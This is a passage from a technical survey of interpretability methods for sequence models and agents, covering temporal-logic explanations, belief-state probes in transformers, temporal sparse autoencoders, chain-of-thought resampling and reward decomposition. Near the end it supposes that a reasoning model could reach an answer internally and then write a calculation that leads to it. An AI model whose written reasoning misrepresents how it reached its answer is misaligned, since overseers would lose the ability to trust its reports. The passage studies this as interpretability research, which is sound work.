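An explanation can also describe only one or two temporal properties of a model. The shuffling test that Sood and Craven applied to the intensive-care network is part of their TIME (Temporal Importance Model Explanation) method, which requires the model and a set of cases with known outcomes. For each feature, TIME determines whether the model relies on the feature, during which window, and whether the order of the values in that window matters.

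To test heart rate, TIME swaps whole heart-rate series between patients across the data and measures how much the model's error increases. It then uses binary search to find the longest stretch at the start of the series that it can replace with almost no effect, lengthening or shortening the stretch until it reaches the limit. In the intensive-care study, that limit was 2.5% of the increase from replacing the whole series. TIME does the same at the end of the series, and the middle that remains is the window. Finally, it shuffles the values inside the window many times and checks whether the error rises by more than chance would explain.

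For the even-ones model, TIME would correctly show that the whole string matters and the order does not. This narrows down the possibilities but doesn't reveal that the model tracks whether the number of ones is even or odd. For the model that subtracts the first heart-rate reading from the last, TIME would show that order matters. But because TIME assumes one unbroken window for each feature, the window would include the middle reading, which the model doesn't use.

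Sood and Craven compared TIME with other methods on 100 artificial classifiers. TIME found 93% of the relevant features, and 3.7% of the features it picked were irrelevant. The next best method, which permutes one timestep at a time, found 83.6%, and 16.4% of its picks were irrelevant. The comparison favoured TIME somewhat, because every relevant feature in these classifiers had a single unbroken window.

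On the intensive-care data, the researchers kept only the 31 important features, set their values outside the windows to zero and trained a new network. Its area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.836. The original network scored 0.838, and 20 networks that used randomly chosen features and windows averaged 0.801. So the chosen windows contain nearly all the information a new network needs.

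TIME also requires series of equal length, with readings at regular intervals and a common starting point. Many hospital records don't meet these conditions unless missing readings are filled in.

### Adding order to local explanations

TIME describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while REX, Liu and Zhang's method, adds conditions about position to explanations of individual cases. Written out, its condition that "never" comes right before "fails" is

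$$\exists j,k:\quad x_j=\text{“never”}\;\wedge\;x_k=\text{“fails”}\;\wedge\;k-j=1$$

Here xⱼ is the word at position j, ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". Neither position is fixed, so the condition applies to sentences of any length.

A similar condition can describe a rise in heart rate. For example, it could require a reading below 75 and then a reading above 90 exactly two hours later. Hourly readings of 70, 80, 95 meet this condition, but 95, 80, 70 do not. Liu and Zhang allow at most two elements in each condition because they expect larger conditions to be slow to compute and hard to understand.

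REX usefully changes LIME's scores by accounting for word order. For the sentence "Bob is not a bad boy", which a transformer rated as positive, LIME gives both "not" and "bad" positive scores. A reader might conclude that "Bob is a bad boy" is also positive. REX gives the highest score to the fact that "not" comes before "bad", and a negative score to each word on its own.

Liu and Zhang altered each test input in 10,000 ways and used the explanations to predict the model's outputs. Coverage is the share of altered inputs for which an explanation gives a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that are correct.

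| Model explained | Coverage: LIME | Coverage: LIME with REX | Precision: LIME | Precision: LIME with REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, sentiment | 10.0% | 46.3% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| Recurrent network, heart traces | 8.2% | 30.7% | 75.3% | 88.1% |
| Transformer, sentiment | 10.0% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 95.6% |

The improvement is large, but the heart-trace results come from only nine anomalies. The alterations also included deleting elements and swapping neighbours, which REX's conditions can describe but ordinary LIME's cannot. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that it is unclear how to alter some series, such as stock prices, realistically.

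A user study also tested whether the explanations helped people predict the recurrent network's ratings. Nineteen computer science students saw explanations of its ratings for five sentences, then predicted its ratings for ten new sentences in each case, with the option of answering "I don't know". With ordinary Anchors explanations, they made predictions for 43.9% of the sentences and got 48.3% of those right. With REX, they made predictions for 68.8% and got 87.3% right. Predicting the model's output is a more demanding test than judging whether an explanation looks convincing, but the new sentences came from the same alteration procedure, so the benefit might be smaller for sentences that people write.

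### The operators of temporal logic

A condition on two positions cannot express that a heart rate stays high, or that it stays low until a patient receives a drug. *Temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences, can express both. Let "low" mean a heart rate below 75 and "high" one above 90. The four basic operators are:

- X (next): X(high) is true if the next reading is high.
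- F (eventually): F(high) is true if the current reading or some later one is high.
- G (always): G(high) is true if the current reading and all later ones are high.
- U (until): U(low, high) is true if a high reading occurs and every reading before it is low.

The operators can be nested, which makes it possible to describe the rise in the heart-rate example:

$$F\big(\text{low}\wedge F(\text{high})\big)$$

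This is true if the heart rate is low at some point and high later. It holds for the readings 70, 80, 95 but not for 95, 80, 70.

Every formula built from these four operators has an equivalent automaton, but some automata have no equivalent formula. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string of any length contains an even or odd number of ones, but no such formula can. Formulas are usually easier to read, however, when the pattern involves "eventually" or "until".

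Time limits let a formula express delay and duration. G[0,2](high) means that the current reading and the next two are all high, so F(G[0,2](high)) is true if there are ever three high readings in a row. The series 95, 95, 95, 70, 70, 70 satisfies it, while 95, 70, 95, 70, 95, 70 does not.

### Searching an agent's games for formulas

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) uses temporal logic to describe how agents fight battles in StarCraft II. An agent's main goal was to destroy the enemy's command centre. It could also attack other buildings to gain reinforcements. Capturing one of these, the Starport, gave it aircraft that the enemy could not shoot down.

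The researchers recorded 1,000 games from each of three agents. One followed six handwritten rules, one was trained with reinforcement learning, and one acted at random. A program turned each game into a *trace*, a record of which of 51 features were true at each timestep. The features included "the enemy has a Starport" and "ground units are attacking the command centre".

They first sorted each agent's games into groups. The sorting took account of how often and how early certain conditions held, and which actions tended to follow one another. Both the handwritten and the trained agent ended up with four groups. Within each group, the researchers searched for formulas that fitted one of two templates. The template for linking a condition to an action is

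$$F\big(C\wedge X(G[0,d;r](A))\big)$$

This means that condition C holds at some point and that the agent then performs action A for at least a share r of an interval of length d, starting from the next timestep. The second template describes an agent that mostly keeps performing an action until it reaches a goal.

The formulas include the share r because an ordinary G would be false even if the agent performed the action 95% of the time. This tolerance makes the formulas less sensitive to order. If "high" has to be true for at least half of six readings, both of the six-hour heart-rate series satisfy the formula, so it doesn't distinguish one long run of high readings from scattered ones.

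The search tries the available features and settings, and then scores each formula by comparing two shares. If p is the share of the agent's games that satisfy the formula and q is the share of the random agent's games that do, the score is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the same KL divergence that FIT uses, and it counts only if p is at least as large as q. A formula that holds in all of the agent's games (p = 1) and half of the random agent's (q = 0.5) scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The comparison with a random agent is needed because many facts about a game are true whoever is playing. Sequeira and colleagues note that the shortest formula that fits all the traces in such a game is always trivial, because many conditions never change.

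For the handwritten agent, the formulas can be checked against its actual rules. In all 207 games in one group, the agent at some point had aircraft and then sent them against the command centre without interruption for 60 steps. The random agent never did this. This formula closely matches one of the handwritten agent's six rules, which sends only the aircraft to attack the command centre when the agent has any.

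Another group contained 224 cautious games. In 44% of them, the enemy had no Starport and the ground units then did nothing for a 200-step interval, which never happened with the random agent. The handwritten agent waits when none of its five attack rules applies, and the absence of a Starport directly blocks only one of them. The formula is true of these games but gives only part of the reason for the waiting. Sequeira and colleagues counted it as a match with the agent's rules.

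The trained agent played worse than the handwritten one, destroying the command centre in 13% of its games compared with 52%. In a group of 158 games, the formulas showed it attacking until it had aircraft and then attacking with them, which explains its wins fairly well. In the largest group, 535 games, its units often tried to capture a secondary building and then wandered around the middle of the map.

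No formula described the wandering, and Sequeira and colleagues took this as a sign that it came from indecision and was not something the agent had learned to do. That seems a weak argument. The search can find only patterns that fit the two templates and the 51 features, and a deliberate attempt to keep away from the enemy might not fit either template. (The same operators can also be used to query the search tree of an agent that plans ahead.)

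### Models that are interpretable by design

Researchers can also build a model out of rules instead of extracting rules from a trained one. Process mining, a field that analyses event logs, has a language called DECLARE for writing such rules, with templates such as "every A leads to a later B". To apply these rules to measurements, a program first converts each stretch of a series into an event, such as "heart rate increases rapidly". A readable classifier, such as a decision tree, can then sort patients by which rules their records satisfy.

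A rule such as "Every dose of the drug leads to a later fall in heart rate" is trivially true for patients who never received the drug, so the classifier has to distinguish them from patients whose heart rate fell after a dose. Event labels also leave out how far the heart rate rose. Adding numerical conditions restores some of this information but makes the rules longer.

*A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series* (Wang, Cheng and Suo, 2025) proposes EXCAP, a neural network that works with whole segments instead of single readings. A separate recurrent network first computes attention weights for the series, and EXCAP places segment boundaries where these weights change sharply. Segments with high average attention serve as the explanation. A fixed map of which variables cause which others then limits the variables the model can use for each prediction. If the map has no arrow from blood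 pressure to the predicted variable, the part of the model that makes that prediction receives no blood pressure data.

Wang and colleagues report that EXCAP is more accurate and interpretable than existing explanation methods. However, its explanations are less specific than rules. A highlighted segment shows when something important happened, but not whether the rise, the peak or the duration mattered. The model also uses frequency information from the entire series, so the highlighted segments may not account for the whole prediction. The map of causes is estimated from data, so any mistake in it carries over to the explanation.

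Decision trees are relatively easy to follow because each branching point tests one feature, such as whether a robot's battery is above 40%, and each end point gives an action. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) point out that a tree normally gives only the next action, while people think in terms of plans. Their trees output several future actions at once, so a user can see a short plan at every timestep.

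They tried two ways of using these plans. In the first, the agent's action is a weighted average of the actions its most recent plans give for the current moment, with more weight on newer plans. Suppose the last three plans give a robot's current speed as 2, 3 and 5 km/h, from oldest to newest, and each plan has half the weight of the next one. The weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so the robot drives at 4 km/h, although the newest plan, which the user sees, gives 5. In the second, the agent carries out the first action of its newest plan, and training makes the remaining actions predict what it will do next. The user sees these predictions, but the agent can still act differently.

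Longer outputs make a tree larger, so Hirota and colleagues also add and remove branches during training, which reduces the tree's size by up to 50%. Their most effective trees began as copies of a neural network that also produced plans. These trees matched the neural networks in three of four simulated environments, with up to 80% fewer parameters. Fewer parameters generally make a tree easier to read, although parameter count does not measure how well people understand it. The branching points test only the current state. The tree can therefore show what the robot plans to do, but not that a falling battery level is the reason, unless the designers include that trend among its inputs.

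### A short rule can be wrong and a faithful one unreadable

With all these methods, a short rule may fit the available sequences without describing how the model works. For example, the heart-rate alarm goes off if the last reading exceeds the first by at least 20. Suppose that in a hospital's records, all and only the patients who triggered the alarm had a low reading followed by a high one. The formula F(low ∧ F(high)) would then predict every alarm in the records. But it would miss a new patient whose heart rate goes from 76 to 100, because 76 does not count as low.

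Better evidence can come from looking for cases where the rule fails. Weiss and colleagues' method does this systematically by running the network on new strings that are likely to expose a disagreement with the rule. Sequeira and colleagues' method needs only recorded games, so it works for any agent, even one that nobody can run again. But recordings cannot show what the agent would have done in situations that never came up.

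A rule that captures everything the model does may be too long to read. Length matters less for automata, because a program can analyse an automaton that is too large for a person to follow. For example, it could check whether the automaton accepts any string without an @ sign. But such a check is only as reliable as the extraction, and the 134-state automaton for the email network would have been useless for this purpose.

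An automaton can agree with a network on every string tested without showing how the network gets its answers. On the even-ones task, one network might switch between two groups of hidden states, while another might keep a running total of the ones and decide at the end whether it is even. Extraction from short strings would produce the same two-state automaton for both, but the second network could fail on long strings, once the total becomes too large for it to represent accurately. An engineer would have to examine the hidden states directly to tell the two networks apart before that happens.

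## How sequence models carry information forward internally

An engineer can investigate what a network's hidden state contains by plotting one of its numbers as the network reads. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied networks that predicted text one character at a time and found individual *cells*, or entries in the hidden state, that tracked line length, quotation marks and brackets. They discovered such cells by plotting their activity, according to *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017). Such a cell can show what information the network still carries at character 60 about a quotation mark at character 5. Scores for the input cannot show this.

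The approach relies on someone recognising a pattern in a plot, and it misses information that the network spreads over many cells. An alternative is to work out beforehand what a good predictor must track, then search for that information across all the network's internal numbers together.

### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with data from *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few states and emits a symbol with each move, but an observer sees only the symbols. (These states belong to the process that produces the data. They are not the hidden state of a network.)

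One of their example processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. In state A it emits 0, in state B it emits 1, and in state C it emits either with equal probability. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, A cannot have produced it, and B is twice as likely as C to have done so. The process has then moved from B to C or from C to A, so the probabilities are now 2/3 for C and 1/3 for A. If another 1 follows, it must have come from C, so the process is now in A and the next symbol will be 0.

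The set of probabilities at each point is the *belief state*. Bayes' rule updates it:

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the row of probabilities before symbol x arrives, and η′ is the row afterwards. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by the bold 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

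A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. An observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows the process is in C, while one who has seen 1 and then 0 knows only that it is equally likely to be in A or B. In both cases the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the symbol after that is always 0 in the first case, and 1 three times out of four in the second. A network that learns only to predict the next symbol still benefits from distinguishing the two cases, because they lead to different predictions one step later.

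Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from such processes and recorded the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer holds at each position and that every layer adds to. Because they had written the processes themselves, they could calculate the correct belief state for every sequence. They then used linear regression to fit b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the residual stream, b is the belief state, and W and c are the fitted numbers. Such a regression is called a *linear probe*.

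For a process called Mess3, with three states and three symbols, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A two-dimensional slice of the transformer's 64 numbers closely reproduced this fractal. The shape emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data held out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting arbitrary numbers to the desired shape.

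In Mess3, however, the next-symbol predictions alone would give much the same picture. A harder test used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol predictions. Distances between the correct belief states matched distances inside the transformer well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between next-symbol predictions matched them poorly (0.31). The full arrangement of belief states appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

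These experiments show that the information is present, but not that the transformer computes it by anything like Bayes' rule, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. The processes they studied had at most five states and three symbols. For natural language, nobody could calculate the correct belief states, and they would be too large to fit into the residual stream without compression.

### How attention approximates the update

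Bayes' rule needs the previous belief state to compute the next one, but attention handles all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 deals with this. Its attention layer computes approximately

$$\bar r=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi\,T^{|z_s}\,T^{\,d-s}-\pi\right)$$

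Here π denotes the starting probabilities and d the current position. For each earlier symbol z at position s, the first term in the brackets is the belief state based on that symbol alone, carried forward d − s steps. Subtracting π leaves a correction, and attention adds up these corrections.

Each correction ignores the other symbols, so the sum can be wrong. For the process that emits 0, 1 and a random bit, two 1s in a row prove that the process is in state A, but the formula gives A a probability of only 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3. In the trained transformer, the numbers after the attention layer also formed an incorrect fractal, whose shape the formula predicted. The next layer turned this fractal into something close to the correct belief states.

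The theory also predicts how quickly old symbols lose influence. In one version of Mess3, the attention weight should fall to 55% of its value with each step back, so a symbol five steps further back gets about 5% as much weight. The measured weights followed this curve and hardly depended on which symbols were involved. This is an unusually exact account of how a trained network treats delay, although the network is tiny.

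### Larger models and more natural text

Language models can pick up an unfamiliar process from examples in their input. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q". The letters came from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which the researchers had designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the last 5,000 letters recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

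The researchers also changed the belief state inside the model. At the last ten positions, they replaced the numbers that corresponded to the current belief state with those for a different one. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the next-letter predictions moved toward those implied by the new belief state. Inserting a random belief state did not move the predictions toward that target. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that changing the information changes the output.

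However, Qwen3.5-9B, the model described in most detail, typically predicted only as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. Intermediate layers often held better predictions than the model's final output, which may explain why belief states can be so easy to recover when the output is mediocre. Probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one, so a high R² alone is weak evidence. Another limitation is that the processes were chosen for their distinctive belief states and because the models could predict them.

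The evidence is weaker for text that looks like ordinary English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while nudging its internal numbers in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer then learned from the text alone. The best probe of this transformer had an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

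A control transformer was trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it had no ring to learn. Its probe still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first transformer's score therefore comes from recognising a direction from its traces in the text, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to reflect knowledge of which changes are likely. Consistent with this, the two transformers did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring cannot help.

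### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead produces a list of candidate patterns. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's internal numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The model's internal numbers at one token are x, and x̂ is their reconstruction. The list f has an entry for each dictionary item, called a feature, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. The SAEs discussed here typically have about 16,000 features, of which around 20 are active at a token. Researchers label a feature, for instance as "plural noun", by reading the passages that activate it.

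Neither equation includes any other token. The training error is a sum with one term per token, so shuffling the tokens' internal numbers would not change it. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that this amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that every position needs about the same number of features. Their measurements of two language models contradict both assumptions. The previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a given token's internal numbers, and these numbers became more complex as the text went on.

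A standard SAE has access to context, because the transformer has already mixed information from earlier tokens into x. But Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that the features it finds are often local and superficial, such as one for "The" at the start of a sentence. They attribute this to the SAE's training method, not the language model.

### Adding time to the dictionary

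The paper's own version reserves 20% of the features for high-level content. An extra term in the training error is lower when these features are similar at neighbouring tokens and different from those in other texts. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should switch on and off.

On the language model Gemma 2-2B, the high-level features changed less from token to token than the corresponding ones in a standard SAE (0.10 against 0.15 on the paper's measure), with almost no loss in reconstruction. This is hardly surprising, since the training objective encouraged it. The features were also better at identifying the subject of an exam question, which is more informative because training used no subject labels. In a smaller model, accuracy on that task fell by 7 percentage points when a plain penalty on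 change replaced the comparison with other texts.

Lubana and colleagues split x into two parts. An attention step computes a predictable part from earlier tokens, and an SAE describes whatever is new. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while standard SAEs grouped them according to the misleading one. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Some of that similarity arises because the predictable parts of neighbouring tokens are computed from mostly the same earlier tokens, but this overlap alone would not make the similarity drop where one event ends and another begins.

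Both designs fix in advance which features carry information over time. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide. Each feature j has a persistent value h, which combines its previous value with its new activation a:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Training sets the coefficient λ for each feature. If λ is 0.9, about 35% of an activation's effect remains after ten tokens. If it is 0.5, only 0.1% remains. Most features were fast, and a few were slow. The slowest features predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as features that researchers had selected using subject labels. In a test with *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads), slow features still indicated that an injection had occurred long after it appeared in a long text.

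The memory in this formula belongs to the SAE, so the SAE's own averaging could make a feature look slow. Luo and colleagues had first checked for persistence with standard SAEs, which lack this memory. After a feature became active, the language model's internal numbers stayed aligned with it for some time, and for longer in continuous documents than in ones assembled from unrelated sentences. At least some of the persistence is therefore in the model. A persistent value doesn't show when a feature became active, because it mixes strength with recency. With λ at 0.9, an activation of 1 ten tokens ago leaves almost the same value as an activation of 0.35 now.

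### A dictionary for hospital records

Yeo and colleagues adapted the idea to models of intensive care, where an explanation has to cover many measurements as well as time. Their SAE has 1,280 entries. Each has a set of weights that determine which measurements it involves, and up to four windows in time with the shape

$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where μ is the centre of the window and σ its width. A window centred on hour 30 with a width of 4 has a weight of 1 at hour 30, 0.61 at hour 34 and 0.01 at hour 42. The SAE calculates the centres anew for each patient, so the same entry can describe a crisis at hour 10 in one patient and at hour 40 in another. Averaged importance scores lose exactly this. A separate network then selects the windows that matter most for each prediction.

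Yeo and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of model, using 28,626 stays from one database and 46,140 from another. The models predicted death, readmission and long stays. The table gives the results of a deletion test, which replaced each deleted reading with the same patient's nearest reading of the same measurement. Higher scores are better.

| Model explained | Temporal SAE | Best other method | Random choice |
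|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on binned values | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| The same, with pretraining | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

Apart from the SAE, the best method in every row was the two-step fix that Ismail and colleagues proposed in 2020. The SAE beat it on four of the five models but did badly on STraTS, which mixes the measurements in a way the SAE's weights cannot separate.

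Removing the time windows hardly changed these faithfulness scores, while removing the sparse weights on measurements lowered them by 58% to 75%. Without the windows, however, entries no longer had a clear place in time. The windows seem to make the explanation easier to read without making it more accurate, so they are poor evidence that the model itself works with such episodes. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 entry labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but a language model had written the labels. In a separate comparison of written explanations, the SAE no longer clearly beat ordinary importance scores once the researchers removed the labels.

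### Steps in a written chain of reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which seems to offer an explanation in plain words. One way to test whether a sentence matters is to delete it, let the model continue from that point many times, and see how the final answers change. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

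p(A) is the distribution of final answers with sentence S in place, and p(A′) is the distribution after resampling, counting only runs in which the replacement sentence T differs in meaning from S. The importance of S is a KL divergence between these distributions, like the scores in FIT. If the model answers "yes" in 90% of runs with S and in 50% without it, the importance is 0.51.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to two open reasoning models. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty ("wait, let me check that") influenced the answer more than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. The finding concerns order as well as content, because a plan affects the answer through the steps that follow it.

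However, a low score is hard to interpret. *Thought Branches* reports that models often regenerate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the answer may stay the same even if the idea was essential. It therefore proposes a second measure, which compares runs in which the idea never appears.

Resampling shows how the text affects the answer, but the text may leave out much of the computation. The models that Balcells and colleagues studied carried belief states that didn't appear in their output. A reasoning model could likewise reach an answer internally and then write a calculation that leads to it. Text with a high resampling score may also fail to explain the answer, since "let me check that" can change the answer without giving a reason for it.

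### Have language models closed the gap?

Somebody could object that the problem is out of date, because language models are sequence models and few models have been studied as much. Researchers can now recover the information a language model carries forward, measure how long it lasts, and change it to see what happens, little of which was possible with importance scores.

The objection is right about much of the problem. Importance scores could not show that the heart-rate model subtracts the first reading from the last. If the model were a recurrent network, an engineer could look for the first reading in its hidden state at hour 2, raise that stored value by 10, and check that the output falls by 10 whatever the last reading is. The methods for doing this come largely from work on language models.

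But much of that attention went to tools that ignored sequence. Bhalla et al. and Lubana et al. both criticized standard SAEs in November 2025, when SAEs were already popular. Counting papers on language therefore overstates how much researchers knew about order and duration.

Text also has no timestamps, so methods built for it can ignore the time between readings. In Persistent SAEs, for example, λ describes decay per token. If the method were applied unchanged to blood tests, it would treat two results ten minutes apart the same as two results a day apart. None of the work on text described here deals with trends in a measured quantity.

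As with importance scores, the most reliable results come from artificial data with a known answer. For real data, such as a novel or a patient's record, nobody has a hidden Markov model to check the results against. The closest substitute is Jerpelea's planted variable, but most of the probe's success there did not depend on how the variable changed over time.

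## Explaining an agent's sequence of decisions

A doctor who sees a high risk score wants to know what in the patient's record produced it. Someone who watches a delivery robot drive past a waiting parcel to reach its charger is more likely to ask what the detour is for, and the answer is a future event. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, argue that agents differ from classifiers in this respect. A classifier handles each case separately, but an agent's earlier actions led to its present state, and the reward for an action may arrive many steps later.

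*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions or a single action. Researchers have not agreed on a standard classification. The survey lists 88 papers on policies that people can read directly, such as decision trees and sets of rules, though some of this work was done mainly to improve performance. A readable policy shows what the agent will do in each state, but not necessarily what it gains by doing so.

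### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each timestep the agent is in a state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. The robot's state might consist of its location, its battery level and the parcels waiting nearby. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

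The agent learns a policy that makes its total reward as high as possible on average. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size, and a reward two steps away for 81%. The expected total for taking action a in state s, and following the policy π from then on, is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right]$$

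Here r is the reward at each timestep and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen. Many agents learn to estimate Q and choose the action with the highest estimate.

Feature scores can explain one of these choices just as they explain a classifier's output. For the robot, they might show that the battery level mattered a lot and the parcel hardly at all. But suppose one robot has to make a long trip every afternoon, and another was penalized during training whenever its battery fell below 40%. Both could learn exactly the same policy. Their feature scores would then be identical and faithful, even though the robots expect different rewards and so charge for different reasons, one to make the trip and the other to avoid a penalty.

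### Two plans with the same Q

Q combines those rewards into one number, which loses their timing. If the robot delivers the waiting parcel, it earns 9 now and nothing afterwards. If it goes to the charger, it earns nothing now and 10 on the next step, from the long trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q is 9 for the parcel and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the charger. An operator who saw only these two values could not tell that one plan earns its reward immediately and the other later.

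Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, deal with this by changing what the agent predicts. Instead of a single total, their agents output the expected reward for each of the next N timesteps. This is possible because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+i}\mid s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right]$$

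With N at 2, the robot would output 9 and 0 for the parcel, and 0 and 10 for the charger.

In the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) applies the method to Atari games, with predictions 40 steps ahead, and shows how to retrain existing agents to make these predictions. An expert can use them to see when the agent predicts it will score, or subtract one action's predictions from another's to see when the choice would make a difference. Feature scores can also be computed for a particular future reward. In Breakout, for example, Towers compares the parts of the screen that matter for the next reward with those that matter for the reward 40 steps away. For people without a technical background, a language model turns the numbers into a written summary.

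An expected reward still combines the size of a reward with its probability. If every delivery earns a reward of 10, an expected reward of 7 means a 70% chance of making the delivery. If rewards vary, an expected reward of 9 could mean a certain 9, or a 50% chance of 18 and otherwise nothing. The predictions are also the agent's own, so they can explain its choice even when they are wrong about what will happen.

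*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) describes a method that maps the states an agent expects to visit after each action, which a list of rewards does not show. In a simulated taxi task, comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two different but equally good plans. In another state, the map showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. The maps are exact for an agent that stores its values in a table, but approximate when a neural network estimates them.

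### Changing at most k actions

After a bad outcome, people often ask what they should have done differently. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) answer this question with an alternative sequence of actions that differs from the one taken in at most k actions.

Knowing the probability of each outcome is not enough to find such a sequence. Suppose that a mild drug cures 50% of patients and a strong drug cures 80%, and that a patient took the mild drug and did not recover. Would the strong drug have worked? Three different answers fit the same cure rates:

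- If everyone who recovers on the mild drug would also recover on the strong one, then out of every 100 patients, the strong drug would help 30 of the 50 whom the mild drug fails. The answer is 60%.
- If the two drugs work independently of each other, the answer is 80%.
- If the strong drug works for everyone whom the mild drug fails, and for 60% of the others, the answer is 100%.

A trial that gives each patient one drug cannot settle the matter, so the method has to assume something about how outcomes arise. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a *Gumbel-Max structural causal model*:

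$$S_{t+1}=\underset{s}{\operatorname{argmax}}\left\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+U_{t,s}\right\}$$

The model scores each possible next state by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the state's probability, and the state with the highest score occurs. The random numbers represent everything about the patient and the moment that the record leaves out. To answer a "what if" question, the method draws many sets of random numbers that are consistent with what really happened, keeps them fixed and changes the action. For the two drugs, this gives 60%. The model rules out implausible changes in outcome, because a different outcome can occur only if the new action raises its probability relative to that of the real outcome.

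The algorithm then works backwards from the last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the best average reward obtainable in the last r steps, starting in state s with at most c changes left:

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big(R(s,a^{*})+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^{*})\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\;\max_{a\neq a^{*}}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big)$$

Here a* is the action actually taken at that step, R is the reward, and P is the counterfactual probability from the causal model. The expression before the comma represents keeping the actual action and saving the change for later, and the one after it represents using a change. When no changes are left, only the actual action is allowed.

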